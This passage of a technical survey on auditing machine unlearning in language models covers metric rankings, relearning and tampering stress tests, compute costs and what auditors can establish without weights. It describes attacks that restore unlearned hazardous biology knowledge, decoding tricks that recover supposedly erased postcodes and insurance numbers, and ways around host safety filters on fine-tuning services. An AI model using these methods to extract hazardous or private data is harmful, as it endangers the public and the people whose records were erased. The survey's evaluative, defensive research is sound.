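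An earlier method from Wang and colleagues comes closer. They argued that a good metric should keep models in the same order after an attack, even though no metric can be expected to give the same scores. They measured the correlation between scores before and after each attack, across two models (Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B), three sizes of forget set and four unlearning methods. The attacks were jailbreak prompts, relearning, decoding the model's intermediate activations, and replacing 5% of the tokens in the text with random ones. Relearning disturbed the scores most. Under relearning, extraction strength preserved the order of the models best and ROUGE worst, which agrees with the later results.

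However, a high correlation can hide a complete failure to unlearn. If three models score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 before relearning and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 after it, the correlation is perfect, but all three now reveal most of the forget set. The recovery ratio would show this if the retain model gained much less. Wang and colleagues also concede that a weak correlation may be caused by the unlearning methods rather than the metric, and that the two causes are hard to tell apart.

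Even extraction strength can wrongly predict which of two models will relearn more. In the first comparison of RMU and FRP by Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, the RMU model had a slightly lower score before relearning, which suggested better unlearning, but it then relearned about eleven times as much as the FRP model.

The table's figures all come from a 1-billion-parameter model and one set of invented biographies. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that critics have called such benchmarks weak measures of progress, and that their own findings need testing on other models and methods. Facts a model learned in a few rounds of fine-tuning may be easier to remove, or to bring back, than facts that appeared many times in its original training.

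*Open-MMUnlearning* tested a model that takes images as well as text, and its ranking of metrics was different. Word-overlap scores took the top two places, whereas ROUGE, which is one such score, was eighth of twelve in Dorna and colleagues' overall ranking. Extraction strength is a reasonable default for text models, but an auditor of another kind of model can't assume it is the best choice.

### From fine-tuning to prompt attacks

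Users of a hosted model cannot alter its weights, so attacks usually come through prompts. A stress test on the weights is still informative if it predicts which prompt attacks will succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested this on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B trained to unlearn hazardous biology knowledge. They made 64 of them by applying eight unlearning methods and saving eight checkpoints from each, and other researchers had released the last one. They then attacked every model in 11 ways and measured its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions.

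Five of the attacks changed only the prompt. One added a handwritten introduction that presented the questions as an answer key checked by experts. Another added text that a language model wrote and revised. The other three searched automatically for token strings that raised accuracy. Two of these searches use the model's gradients, so an auditor needs the weights to run them, but anyone could then send the finished prompt to a hosted model.

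Of the other six attacks, two perturbed the model's activations, one pruned 15% of its weights, and three trained it further. One of these three trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, a method Che and colleagues call benign fine-tuning. The other two used biology papers; one updated all the weights and the other only a small adapter.

Che and colleagues designed every attack to work on all questions at once. This largely avoids the problem that an attack fitted to a single question can make the model produce an answer it never knew, as soft token attacks do.

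The table shows accuracy for the best checkpoint from some of the methods. ELM trains the model to imitate one that lacks knowledge of the subject. Representation rerouting turns the activations for hazardous text away from their original direction. TAR trains the model to withstand a simulated fine-tuning attack. The last column is a score from 0 to 1 for written answers.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on weights or activations | Quality of written answers |
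|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

For 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks raised accuracy at least as much as the best prompt attack. Che and colleagues then made the same comparison with a prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Only the co-authors from the institute knew how the attack worked, so the others could not have prepared for it. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

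An auditor can therefore treat the fine-tuning result as a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve. If hazardous knowledge doesn't return after fine-tuning, prompts are unlikely to bring it out. But prompts may also fail to bring out knowledge that fine-tuning does restore. In the model unlearned with representation rerouting, fine-tuning and other tampering attacks raised accuracy to 0.66, while the best prompt reached only 0.28. For ELM the corresponding figures are 0.71 and 0.38. A company that offers the rerouted model only through a chat window would learn from the stress test that the knowledge is still in the weights, but it would greatly overestimate how much users could extract.

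Small gains from prompts also need careful interpretation. The best prompt raised the original model's score from 0.70 to 0.75, although that model had not undergone unlearning. A rise of one or two points, as for TAR and GradDiff, could likewise come from a better prompt rather than from recovering hidden knowledge.

Milder changes to the weights better predicted which models were more vulnerable to prompts than training on biology papers did, which mostly set an upper limit on the success of prompt attacks. The success of pruning, benign fine-tuning and disturbed activations correlated with that of prompt attacks. The correlations were weaker for the institute's attack, but still clear for pruning and benign fine-tuning. This may be because a small disturbance restores only the knowledge that unlearning hid most lightly, which a clever prompt might also reach, whereas training on the subject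 can undo changes that are harder to reverse.

Che and colleagues also tried to predict how well the most successful prompt attack on a model would work from the results of other attacks, leaving out one unlearning method at a time. With four attacks as predictors, allowing attacks on weights or activations among the four raised the fit from 0.77 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Including such attacks did not consistently improve predictions of the average success of prompt attacks, which other prompt attacks predicted best, so stress tests are most useful for estimating the worst case.

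These results did not carry over well to a different test of the same subject. Che and colleagues also gave the models the institute's evaluation of hazardous biology capabilities, and scores on it correlated with WMDP accuracy at 0.64. After they accounted for WMDP accuracy, the success of most attacks on WMDP correlated only weakly with the remaining differences in the institute's evaluation. The exceptions were pruning and benign fine-tuning. An auditor who stress-tests a model on multiple-choice questions therefore learns much less about whether it could help with a laboratory task than about how it handles those questions.

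Of the 65 models, 64 come from only eight training runs, so the study has fewer than 65 independent cases. Che and colleagues advise against reading their significance values as formal tests. Every prompt attack in the unlearning experiments also used a single message. When the researchers repeated the study on nine other models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them, a commercial attack that unfolds over several messages often did better than fine-tuning. The cautious estimate from fine-tuning may therefore fail when users can send several messages.

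The paper is inconsistent about how much training the attacks used. Its text says that all fine-tuning took at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but its list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 examples. The most striking result doesn't depend on those longer runs, because a single step on 64 excerpts from harmless biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. One step on harmless text could hardly have taught the models that much hazardous biology.

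### Reading activations instead of retraining

Some researchers hope to predict recovery by inspecting the unlearned model's activations or weights, without training it further. An auditor would still need access to the weights, but could examine many models quickly.

Lee and colleagues' Unlearning Depth Score relies on copying activations into the original model, one layer at a time. Let d_ret be the fall in the log-probability of the answer's key words when the activations come from the retain model, and d_unl the fall when they come from the unlearned model. A layer counts only if d_ret is above 0.05, since otherwise it holds little knowledge specific to the forget set. The share of knowledge erased at a layer is

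e = d_unl / d_ret, limited to the range from 0 to 1

and the score for a question is the average of e over the layers that count, weighted by d_ret.

In one example, a model trained to answer "I don't know" should have forgotten that an invented author writes historical fiction. At layer 13, the retain model's activations lowered the log-probability by 1.299 and the unlearned model's by 0.299, so e is 0.23. The overall score was 0.21, far below the 0.77 that best separated models with and without the knowledge. Logit lens, an older technique that translates activations directly into words, gave 0.80 for the same question, which would have suggested that the fact was mostly gone. The activations had changed too much to be translated directly, but the original model's later layers could still recover the fact from them.

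The depth score scored 0.95 for faithfulness and robustness combined, the highest of 20 metrics. It scored 0.97 for quantization and 0.90 for relearning. Lee and colleagues conclude that a developer can measure the depth score once, without retesting after quantization and relearning.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence for it, which is only that the depth score stays stable. They explain the stability by saying that one epoch of training restores a model's answers without changing much of the deeper knowledge that the score measures. If so, the score could stay the same while the model begins to give forgotten answers again. The depth score could replace a relearning test only if high scores before training went together with little recovery in the answers afterward. Stability alone is not enough, since paraphrased probability was just as stable under relearning, at 0.90, and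 nobody would rely on it.

The depth score can still show an auditor where unlearning was shallow. In one model trained to say it doesn't know, yes-or-no questions averaged 0.62, while questions about names, book titles and biographies all scored below 0.05. An auditor could concentrate a relearning test on these low-scoring questions. The score also works to some extent without a retain model. Lee and colleagues got almost the same ranking of the 150 models using only d_unl, with a rank correlation of 0.994, but no fixed value then represents real absence of the knowledge. An auditor could therefore choose the best of several models, but couldn't tell whether it is good enough.

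Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, did compare their measure with the success of attacks. They ask how much a model's activations reveal about whether a text belongs to the forget set. Let Y be the answer to that question, B the original model's activations and U the unlearned model's. The information that B and U together carry about Y has four parts:

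I(Y; B, U) = only in B + only in U + shared by both + available only from the combination

Unlearning removed the part found only in B. Goel and colleagues call the shared part residual knowledge. They estimate it by training one simple classifier on each model's final-layer activations and penalising disagreement between the two classifiers.

On TOFU with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, residual knowledge was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU, compared with 0.002 for a retain model. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit, so 0.41 bits is a large amount.

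They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on a small harmless dataset. Attack success correlated with residual knowledge at 0.60, 0.65 and 0.71 in three model families, but with Min-K++, a membership inference score, at only 0.39 to 0.51. The comparison favors the new measure because Min-K++ is a weak baseline. In Dorna and colleagues' tests, it had the lowest faithfulness of the four membership inference metrics and the lowest relearning value in the table. Extraction strength would have been a stronger baseline. The paper describes the 0.39 to 0.71 figures as correlations in one place and regression coefficients in another, so the exact size of the correlations is uncertain.

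The low value for RMU is more troubling, because by this measure RMU removed more than any other method tested, yet models unlearned with RMU relearned quickly in the experiments by Chen, Hsieh and colleagues on the same benchmark. The models and settings differed, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. RMU pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a random vector, so they have little in common with the original ones even if the weights still contain the facts. A little training can then undo the push, which plausibly explains both the low value and the fast relearning.

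Goel and colleagues' estimate is a lower bound on the information the two models share, so a value near zero can't certify successful unlearning, although they suggest it might. A high value is good evidence that information remains, but a low one may only mean that a simple classifier could not find it.

### Comparing changes in the weights

TRIAGE, the framework by Ataee and Triantafillou, looks at how sensitive the weights are to a text. For each weight, it takes the gradient of the model's prediction error on each passage, squares it and averages over the passages. If F is the list of these averages before unlearning and F′ the list after it, the shift is

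‖F − F′‖ / ‖F‖

The shift is computed for the forget set, for harmless text from the same field, and for Wikipedia. A shift concentrated on the forget set suggests a precise edit. Similar shifts on all three suggest general damage, and a shift below 1.5% on every text means the edit had almost no effect.

On Llama 3.1 8B with WMDP, RMU produced a shift of 7.05% on the hazardous text, 6.04% on neighbouring harmless text and 0.24% on Wikipedia. TRIAGE classifies this as partially localized, the category closest to what a developer would want. Yet RMU was one of the two methods whose models regained the most in Ataee and Triantafillou's relearning tests. They warn that a large shift shows that the model changed but does not prove that the knowledge is gone, and they present TRIAGE as a complement to behavioural tests.

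A very small shift may be more informative. Three methods changed the sensitivities on the hazardous text by less than 0.1%. If a model with so small a change still scored low on WMDP, an auditor would have good reason to suspect suppression. This inference would be weaker on TOFU, because the model learned those facts through brief fine-tuning and removing them may require only a slight change.

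Chen, Hsieh and colleagues used the forget-retain alignment gap to compare each weight's change with its importance to the forget and retain sets. This measure uses similar inputs but comes much closer to predicting relearning. Its rank correlation with the amount of recovered knowledge was −0.78.

To see what these correlations are worth, take two unlearned models at random and guess from a measure which of them will relearn more. Tossing a coin is right half the time. If the measure and the amount recovered jointly follow a bell curve, a correlation of strength r is right with probability

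1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

By this calculation, Goel and colleagues' residual knowledge would get 70% to 75% of pairs right, Min-K++ 63% to 67%, and the alignment gap about 79%. The last figure includes a small adjustment because −0.78 is a rank correlation. The figures come from different models and attacks, so the ranking of the three measures is tentative, but even the best would get about one pair in five wrong.

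That is good enough to discard the worst of several dozen checkpoints before running relearning tests on the rest. It is too unreliable for judging a single model, and it would save little work there anyway. An auditor needs the original and unlearned weights, the forget set and the retain set to compute the alignment gap. Anyone who has all of these could run a relearning test instead.

### Choosing models by the score

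A correlation measured on existing models may weaken once developers start choosing their models by the measure. Dorna and colleagues' comparison of eight unlearning methods shows how strongly the choice of metrics can affect the outcome. They gave each method 27 tuning runs and selected the versions that did best on forgetting and general usefulness. GradDiff ranked first on those two qualities, with a score of 0.87. When they added privacy, measured by resemblance to a model that had never seen the forgotten data, GradDiff fell to last place with a score of 0.009. The tuning had favored versions of GradDiff that made the forgotten answers so improbable that the model no longer resembled one that had never seen them.

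Lee and colleagues recommend adding the depth score to the criteria for choosing a model. In their test, this led them to choose a version of NPO trained at a learning rate of 0.00005 instead of 0.00002, which raised the depth score by 0.20. A larger change to the weights might mean deeper removal, but it might also mean more distorted activations. The depth score cannot always distinguish the two, because it is capped at 1 however far the activations move beyond the retain model's. Lee and colleagues therefore advise checking general usefulness as well. A relearning test on the two versions of NPO would show more directly whether the higher score reflects deeper removal.

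There is such a test for the alignment gap, because FRP, the pruning method from the same paper, is built around the same idea as the measure. FRP resisted relearning better than RMU, but it would still fail a longer test, since after ten epochs of training on TOFU its extraction strength was about twice the retain model's.

Developers can also tune against the stress test itself. TAR does this by simulating fine-tuning attacks during unlearning. It was the only method in Che and colleagues' comparison that kept accuracy below 0.40 under every attack, but the resulting model often could not write fluent text. If an auditor publishes the exact learning rate, training text and number of steps in advance, developers can tune against those settings. Che and colleagues avoided this problem through an arrangement with the UK AI Security Institute in which the people preparing the models did not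 know the final attack. This arrangement would work equally well for a relearning test.

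## How much more do stress tests cost?

Dorna and colleagues would keep stress tests for final audits, partly because they say relearning and quantization both have the computational demands of training. Relearning does involve training, but often so little that measuring the model afterwards takes more computation. Quantization by plain rounding involves no training. Stress tests become demanding when they need a lot of memory, when an auditor repeats them many times, or when an outsider first has to obtain the weights.

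### Counting passes through the model

In a forward pass, a model processes text and produces predictions. A backward pass calculates how each weight contributed to the error, so that training can adjust the weights, and takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. Che and colleagues counted both kinds of pass for the 11 attacks they ran on Llama 3 8B.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
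|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning (three kinds) | 1–16 | 1–16 |
| Pruning | 224 | 0 |
| Disturbed activations (two kinds) | 600 | 600 |
| BEAST, a prompt search without gradients | 630 | 0 |
| PAIR, in which a language model writes and revises the prompt | 1,920 | 0 |
| AutoPrompt, a gradient-guided prompt search | 2,560–12,800 | 10–50 |
| GCG, a gradient-guided prompt search | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 |

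By this count, the longest prompt search needs 1,600 times as many forward passes as the longest fine-tuning run. The ratio would still be more than 500 if some fine-tuning runs took 50 steps, as the paper's list of settings indicates.

The passes are not directly comparable, however. Che and colleagues warn that the length of the texts varied between attacks, so the number of passes is not a consistent measure of computation. Batch size also matters. One of their fine-tuning runs took a single step on 64 texts, and another took 16 steps on 8 texts each. The second made 16 times as many passes but processed only twice as many texts. The prompt searches may have used much smaller batches. PAIR's 1,920 passes equal 30 rounds over the 64 questions used to develop the attacks, which would be consistent with one question per pass.

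If each pass of a gradient-guided search handles one question of 150 tokens, the shortest search takes about twice as much computation as 16 fine-tuning steps on 8 texts of 512 tokens, and the longest takes about 20 times as much. This gap is much smaller than the table suggests. The table also doesn't show that an auditor can take a prompt found on one model and try it on others, as Che and colleagues did with GCG, while fine-tuning has to start again for every model.

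### An estimate for one relearning test

Two common rules of thumb give a rough idea of the computation in a relearning test. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter and token, and running a model takes about 2. Take a model with 8 billion parameters, and train it twice on 128 texts of 512 tokens:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (128 × 512 × 2) ≈ 6 × 10^15 operations

Then run a set of black-box metrics with 4,000 prompts, at 300 tokens each including the answers:

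2 × (8 × 10^9) × (4,000 × 300) ≈ 2 × 10^16 operations

The metrics take about three times as much computation as the training. On a processor that sustains 10^14 operations per second, the training would take about one minute and the metrics just over three. Metrics that require the model to generate text would take longer, because it generates one token at a time, which leaves much of the processor idle.

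An auditor who measures the model, trains it and measures it again therefore uses about 2.3 times as much computation as one who measures it once. Most of the extra computation comes from the second measurement. The ratio depends on the assumptions. With only 400 prompts, for example, the training would take about three times as much computation as each measurement.

Ataee and Triantafillou report that unlearning a model took 10 to 15 minutes on a machine with three A100 GPUs. Evaluating it with TRIAGE, which computes gradients but doesn't change the weights, took 2 to 3 hours for models of up to 8 billion parameters.

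They did not time their relearning test, but it made five passes over 50 documents, or 250 texts in all. Most of their unlearning runs processed 500 batches of four, or at least 2,000 texts. If each text took about as long in both, relearning would have taken one or two minutes, roughly a hundredth of the time taken by the inspection that left the weights unchanged.

Quantization takes even less computation. Plain rounding needs a few operations per weight, or fewer than 10^11 for the whole model, which is tens of thousands of times less than the relearning run above. Dorna and colleagues used the bitsandbytes library, which rounds the weights without training. GPTQ and AWQ need more computation than plain rounding, but they don't train on the forget set either. Most of the added computation in a quantization test therefore comes from running the metrics a second time.

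### Memory

Memory is a better reason to call relearning expensive. Running a model at 16 bits takes 2 bytes of memory per parameter. Full training with AdamW, the usual optimizer, typically takes about 16, because the machine also holds the gradients, a more precise copy of the weights and two running averages for each weight.

Low-rank adapters avoid most of this, because only the small added matrices need gradients and running averages. An auditor of Llama 3.1 8B using the adapters that Ataee and Triantafillou used for relearning would train about 42 million numbers, or half a percent of the model. The estimates in the table leave out the working memory for the text, which grows with batch size and text length.

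| Use | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model at 4 bits | 4 GB | 35 GB |
| Running the model at 16 bits | 16 GB | 140 GB |
| Training adapters on the 16-bit model | 17 GB | 143 GB |
| Training all the weights | 128 GB | 1,120 GB |

One large data-centre GPU of the A100 generation, with 80 GB of memory, can run the 8-billion-parameter model or train adapters on it. Full training needs at least two of these GPUs for that model and 14 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Dorna and colleagues report that experiments on their 1-billion-parameter model need 20 GB and take 15 minutes, but that training at 8 billion parameters and above often needs several high-end GPUs. Their software can split a model across GPUs or move part of the data to ordinary memory, which reduces the hardware needed but usually slows training.

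Relearning with adapters takes little more memory than the metrics do. But adapters may give a different result from full training, and Che and colleagues found that neither was consistently the stronger attack. Their cautious estimate of what prompt attacks could achieve relied on the stronger of the two, so an auditor who can train only adapters loses some of that caution.

Loading the model at 4 bits saves more memory. Ataee and Triantafillou did this to fit Qwen3-32B, their largest model, on their machine. But rounding the weights to 4 bits may itself restore the unlearned knowledge, so knowledge that an auditor finds after relearning may have returned before the training began. The auditor can separate the two effects by also measuring the 4-bit model before relearning.

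Even at 4 bits, evaluating Qwen3-32B with TRIAGE took 9 to 10 hours per version, or up to 30 GPU-hours if the job kept all three GPUs busy. That was after Ataee and Triantafillou had reduced the number of samples for one of the two measures. Running two of the other benchmarks in full on this model exceeded their budget. They ran the relearning test only on the 8-billion-parameter model, so their timings do not show how much computation relearning takes on a model above 30 billion parameters. By the rules of thumb, the computation for both relearning and the metrics grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so the ratio between them should stay about the same.

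### Repeating the test

A single relearning run is rarely enough, because the result depends on the optimizer, the learning rate and the training text. Che and colleagues list nine fine-tuning settings for their unlearned models. By their step counts, all nine together process about 2,200 texts and take roughly 5 × 10^16 operations, less than three runs of the metric suite in the estimate above. But the auditor also has to measure the model again after each fine-tuning run, which would take more than three times as much computation as the training.

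Suppose an auditor chooses four settings and repeats each with three random seeds, for 12 runs. Relearning also needs controls, so the auditor repeats the 12 runs on a retain model and on a model whose knowledge is known to be only suppressed. The 36 runs, with the metrics computed after each, would take about 9 × 10^17 operations, or two and a half hours on the processor assumed above. At an assumed rent of $3 per hour, this would cost about $8, or under $80 if the hardware ran at a tenth of that speed.

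Relearning tests take much more computation if a developer runs them on every version during development. Twelve relearning runs on each of 27 versions, the number Dorna and colleagues used to tune each method, would make 324 runs, not counting controls. Together with the metrics, these runs would take about 16 times as much computation as measuring each version once, or 23 hours instead of an hour and a half. The advice to save stress tests for the end makes sense here, at least for relearning. A quantization test on all 27 versions would only double the computation needed for measurement.

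The metrics account for three quarters of the computation in these relearning runs, so the developer would save more by asking fewer questions after each run than by shortening the training. Asking fewer questions would make the score less precise, which matters little for a large recovery but could hide a small one.

### Output tests that need many models

Some tests that use only a model's outputs take far more compute than relearning. For example, sampling 200 answers to each of 400 questions, at 50 tokens per answer, generates 4 million tokens. On the 8-billion-parameter model, that takes about 6 × 10^16 operations, ten times as many as the relearning run. Using a judge model of the same size to process 200 tokens for each answer adds another 3 × 10^17 operations.

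Strong membership inference can take far more compute still. The simple forms take one forward pass per text, but Du, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* that they are too lenient. A model may assign a text high probability because it resembles others in the training data, so the test can fail to separate trained texts from unseen ones even before unlearning.

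In their alternative, U-LiRA+, the auditor first gives some texts deliberately wrong labels, such as "negative" for an enthusiastic film review. A model is unlikely to produce such a label unless it trained on that example. The auditor adds half of these texts to a model's training data, has the model unlearn them, and then checks whether its outputs still reveal which half was added.

To answer it, the auditor trains shadow models that imitate the audited model. For each text, one shadow model trains on it and then unlearns it, while another trains on the same data without it. Repeating this with different training data produces two sets of scores. The auditor fits a bell curve to each set and checks which curve makes the audited model's score more likely.

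The procedure as written needs 2 × N × T training runs and N × T unlearning runs for N texts and T repetitions, so 64 texts and ten repetitions require 1,280 training runs and 640 unlearning runs. Du and colleagues tested models of 1.3 and 1.4 billion parameters. If each training run on the larger model covered a million tokens, the 1,280 training runs alone would take about 10^19 operations. That is around 1,700 times the relearning estimate, for a model less than a fifth of the size. An auditor could reduce the number of runs by putting a random half of the texts into each shadow model's training data, so that each model can be used to test all the texts.

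The extra work can change the audit's result. In one test with gradient ascent, U-LiRA+ identified 17.23% of the unlearned texts at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, while an earlier method that also used shadow models, but without the wrong labels, identified 1.63%. However, an auditor needs at least a thousand unseen texts to check such a low false-alarm rate directly, which adds more work.

U-LiRA+ also needs much more than query access to a model. The auditor has to insert texts before training, know how the developer trains and unlearns, and have similar data for the shadow models. It therefore suits a developer checking an unlearning method better than an outsider checking whether one person's records are gone.

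Training the retain model, which both kinds of test use, can take more compute than any other part of an audit. On TOFU it requires only fine-tuning, but five passes over the 3,600 question-and-answer pairs in the retain set still process 45 times as many pairs as one relearning pass over the 400 in the forget set. If the knowledge came from the original training, the auditor would have to train a new model from scratch. With 8 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, that would take about 5 × 10^23 operations, nearly 80 million times the relearning estimate.

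Privacy scores can use closely matched unseen texts instead. Dorna and colleagues could make these for TOFU by generating more fictional authors with the same language model and prompts used for the originals. Nobody can do the same for a newspaper's archive or a patient's records. Relearning on text from which the model cannot learn the answers may avoid the expense.

### Staff time and access

At these prices, the people running an audit may cost more than the computation. Che and colleagues' table lists their handwritten prompt at zero passes, but they settled on it only after trying versions by hand. They also tried translated questions and prompts with many examples, and dropped both because they consistently failed. The table includes none of this work. Relearning also takes staff time, because someone has to choose the settings, check that the training text does not contain the answers,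 and make sure the model still works afterwards.

Shared software removes some of this work. Dorna and colleagues' framework includes relearning and quantization tests alongside the ordinary metrics, and a user can start an experiment with one command. A developer who already has the weights and the forget set therefore needs to do little more than choose the settings and read the results to add a stress test to the final audit.

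An outside auditor may first have to negotiate access to the weights, and the legal and security costs can far exceed the computing costs. Black-box metrics avoid this expense only if they work through the access the auditor already has. The gradient-guided prompt searches also need the weights, and they take more computation than brief fine-tuning.

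## What can an auditor establish without the weights?

An auditor without the weights can refute most claims a developer might make about unlearning, but can support only the weakest.

### Four claims and the access they need

The claims in the table run roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Access that could refute it | Access that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| The service does not output the data | Text only | Text only, for the prompts and settings tested |
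| No feasible prompt extracts the data | Text only | Weight access, or fine-tuning access with known settings |
| The weights no longer hold the data | Text only if the model leaks; otherwise token probabilities, fine-tuning or weight access | Weight access with suitable controls |
| The model matches one never trained on the data | Text only if the answers are abnormal; otherwise token probabilities | Repeated runs of the developer's training and unlearning, and proof that the served model came from them |

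The first claim is only about the service as users see it. If 3,000 sampled answers contain no leak, the leak rate for prompts of that kind is probably below 0.1%, because the 95% upper confidence limit is about three divided by the number of answers sampled. That estimate holds only while the developer keeps the same model, filter and sampling settings.

An auditor can refute the claim that no feasible prompt extracts the data by finding one that does, as long as the prompt doesn't contain the data itself. Failed prompts give the claim little support, since nobody can try every prompt. If the model still lacks the knowledge after fine-tuning, that is better evidence than many failed prompts, because fine-tuning nearly always matched or beat prompt attacks in Che and colleagues' experiments.

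A leak is also evidence that the weights still hold the data, unless the product retrieved the answer from a document or a saved conversation. An auditor with only a chat window may be unable to rule out retrieval. Evidence that the weights no longer hold the data has to come from stress tests that a model with suppressed knowledge would fail. Inspecting activations, as Goel and colleagues do, also requires the weights.

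A developer's claim that an unlearned model matches one never trained on the deleted data can be wrong in two ways. First, the unlearned model may still respond to the deleted texts as if it had been trained on them. Du and colleagues could identify unlearned texts from such responses, though their method requires the auditor to insert texts before training. Second, the unlearned model may behave more strangely than a retrained model would. A retrained model asked for a postcode that wasn't in its training data will usually give a plausible but invented one, so a model that replies with a long string of sevens and sixes does not match it. An auditor can see this mismatch with access only to the model's text output.

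The last claim does not always imply the first. A model retrained without one newspaper's archive may have learned about the same events from other newspapers, and would then still output facts about them.

### Masks around an intact model

*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) divides a language model into three parts: a step that modifies the user's input, the network that computes token probabilities, and a decoding rule that picks tokens. A developer can make the model appear to forget by changing any of the three, but only changing the network alters the weights.

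Prompt-based unlearning changes the input step, for example by adding a system prompt that forbids certain answers. Decoding-based unlearning changes the last step. In one such method, the developer trains a second model that remembers the forget set and subtracts its scores from those of the original:

final score = original score − κ × second model's score

Suppose the original model gives the correct name a score of 8 and a wrong name 5, while the second model gives them 6 and 1. With κ set to 1, subtracting the second model's scores from the original's leaves 2 and 4, so the service outputs the wrong name. Anyone with the original weights can skip the subtraction and get the correct name.

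With weight access, an auditor can immediately expose both kinds of masking by running the network without the added prompt or with ordinary decoding. An auditor with text access sees only the combined result of all three parts. A clever prompt may override a system prompt, but it cannot switch off a subtraction made after the network has run. Hu, Tian and colleagues argue that neither kind of masking satisfies the right to erasure in European law. They are right that the knowledge is still in the weights, but a regulator may not agree with their legal conclusion.

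### Private details among the least probable tokens

Unlearning by fine-tuning changes the network, so an auditor has to work harder to find out what remains. Hu, Tian and colleagues tested five such methods on records of 400 invented people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. They trained DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B until the models reproduced every record exactly, then unlearned one type of detail for a few people at a time.

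Personal details such as insurance numbers simplify an audit. Nobody can infer one person's number from another's, and a random guess has a one in a billion chance of being right. If the model produces the full number, the auditor hardly needs a retain model to conclude that it was in the training data. A correct blood type is much weaker evidence, since a random guess among the eight types is right one time in eight.

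The recovery method exploits the fact that gradient ascent lowers the correct token's probability, which often makes the correct digit the least probable of the ten. The auditor supplies the opening of the answer, then at each position picks the least probable of the characters that could appear there.

One model had unlearned postcodes through gradient ascent with a penalty for changing its predictions on the retain set. When asked for the postcode of a fictional person, Taylor Zimmerman, it replied with a run of sevens, sixes and eights. Picking the least probable characters instead gave the correct postcode, N5J2E7. Across the whole forget set, Hu, Tian and colleagues recovered about 97% of the postcode characters this way, while random guessing would get about 7%. The same decoding did not improve the postcodes or insurance numbers produced by a model retrained without the forget set.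 The postcode test covered five people, with four wordings of each question, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

More unlearning could even make recovery easier. As training with GradDiff continued, ordinary answers grew steadily less accurate, while the least probable tokens revealed increasingly more. An auditor relying on ordinary answers would have concluded that the unlearning was improving.

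A different rule works for a model trained to say it doesn't know. The auditor picks the most probable permitted character, because that training makes the refusal more probable but does not directly lower the probability of the correct answer. The table gives the error before and after this change in decoding. An error of 0 means every answer is correct.

| Detail | DeepSeek-7B, ordinary | DeepSeek-7B, restricted | Qwen3-8B, ordinary | Qwen3-8B, restricted |
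|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood type | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Year of birth | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Postcode | 0.47 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Insurance number | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.27 |

NPO was more resistant. Its ordinary answers were wrong less often than those of the gradient-ascent models, but restricting the characters made them only slightly more accurate. A wider search that kept the N most probable postcodes found candidates closer to the truth than N random ones whenever N was at least 10. This suggests that traces remained, although an attacker would not know which candidate was closest. Running the same search on the retrained model would have made the comparison more convincing.

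Quantization added little. After gradient ascent with the prediction penalty, the error on insurance numbers was 1.00 at both full precision and 4 bits. Picking the least probable digits reduced the error to 0.11 at full precision, but only to 0.80 at 4 bits. An auditor who can access only a 4-bit version may therefore miss information recoverable from the full-precision weights.

Hu, Tian and colleagues call their approach white-box auditing and assume that the auditor knows which unlearning method the developer used, but the recovery uses only the model's output scores. A hosted service could support it if customers could write the start of the reply and read the probability of every permitted character. A service that lists only the few most probable tokens leaves out the ones needed for the recovery. An auditor who doesn't know the unlearning method can try both decoding rules, though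 this produces a few more chance matches on details such as blood type.

### Relearning through a hosted interface

With fine-tuning access, the auditor uploads training text, the host trains a private copy of the model on it, and the auditor questions the copy. Deeb and Roger's design suits this arrangement. The auditor uploads some of the forgotten facts, then asks the copy about others that do not follow from them. If the copy's accuracy on those is well above chance, the weights must still have held them, provided that the host trained the unlearned model and not an older version.

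A failed attempt to recover the knowledge is much harder to interpret than a successful one, because the host controls most of the training. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues found that the same unlearned model can pass or fail depending on the learning rate and the optimizer. If the host does not disclose them, the auditor cannot tell whether the knowledge is gone or the training was too weak. Being able to double or halve an undisclosed learning rate helps only a little. The host may also train a small adapter instead of all the weights, which can miss knowledge that full training would recover.

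A host may also make a false pass more likely by rejecting training files about hazardous biology, adding its own safety examples to the customer's data, or blocking some of the trained copy's answers. Auditors can get around some of this by training on harmless background text, which Hu, Fu and colleagues showed can be enough to bring knowledge back. They can also ask multiple-choice questions, since a filter that looks for dangerous text is unlikely to block a single-letter answer.

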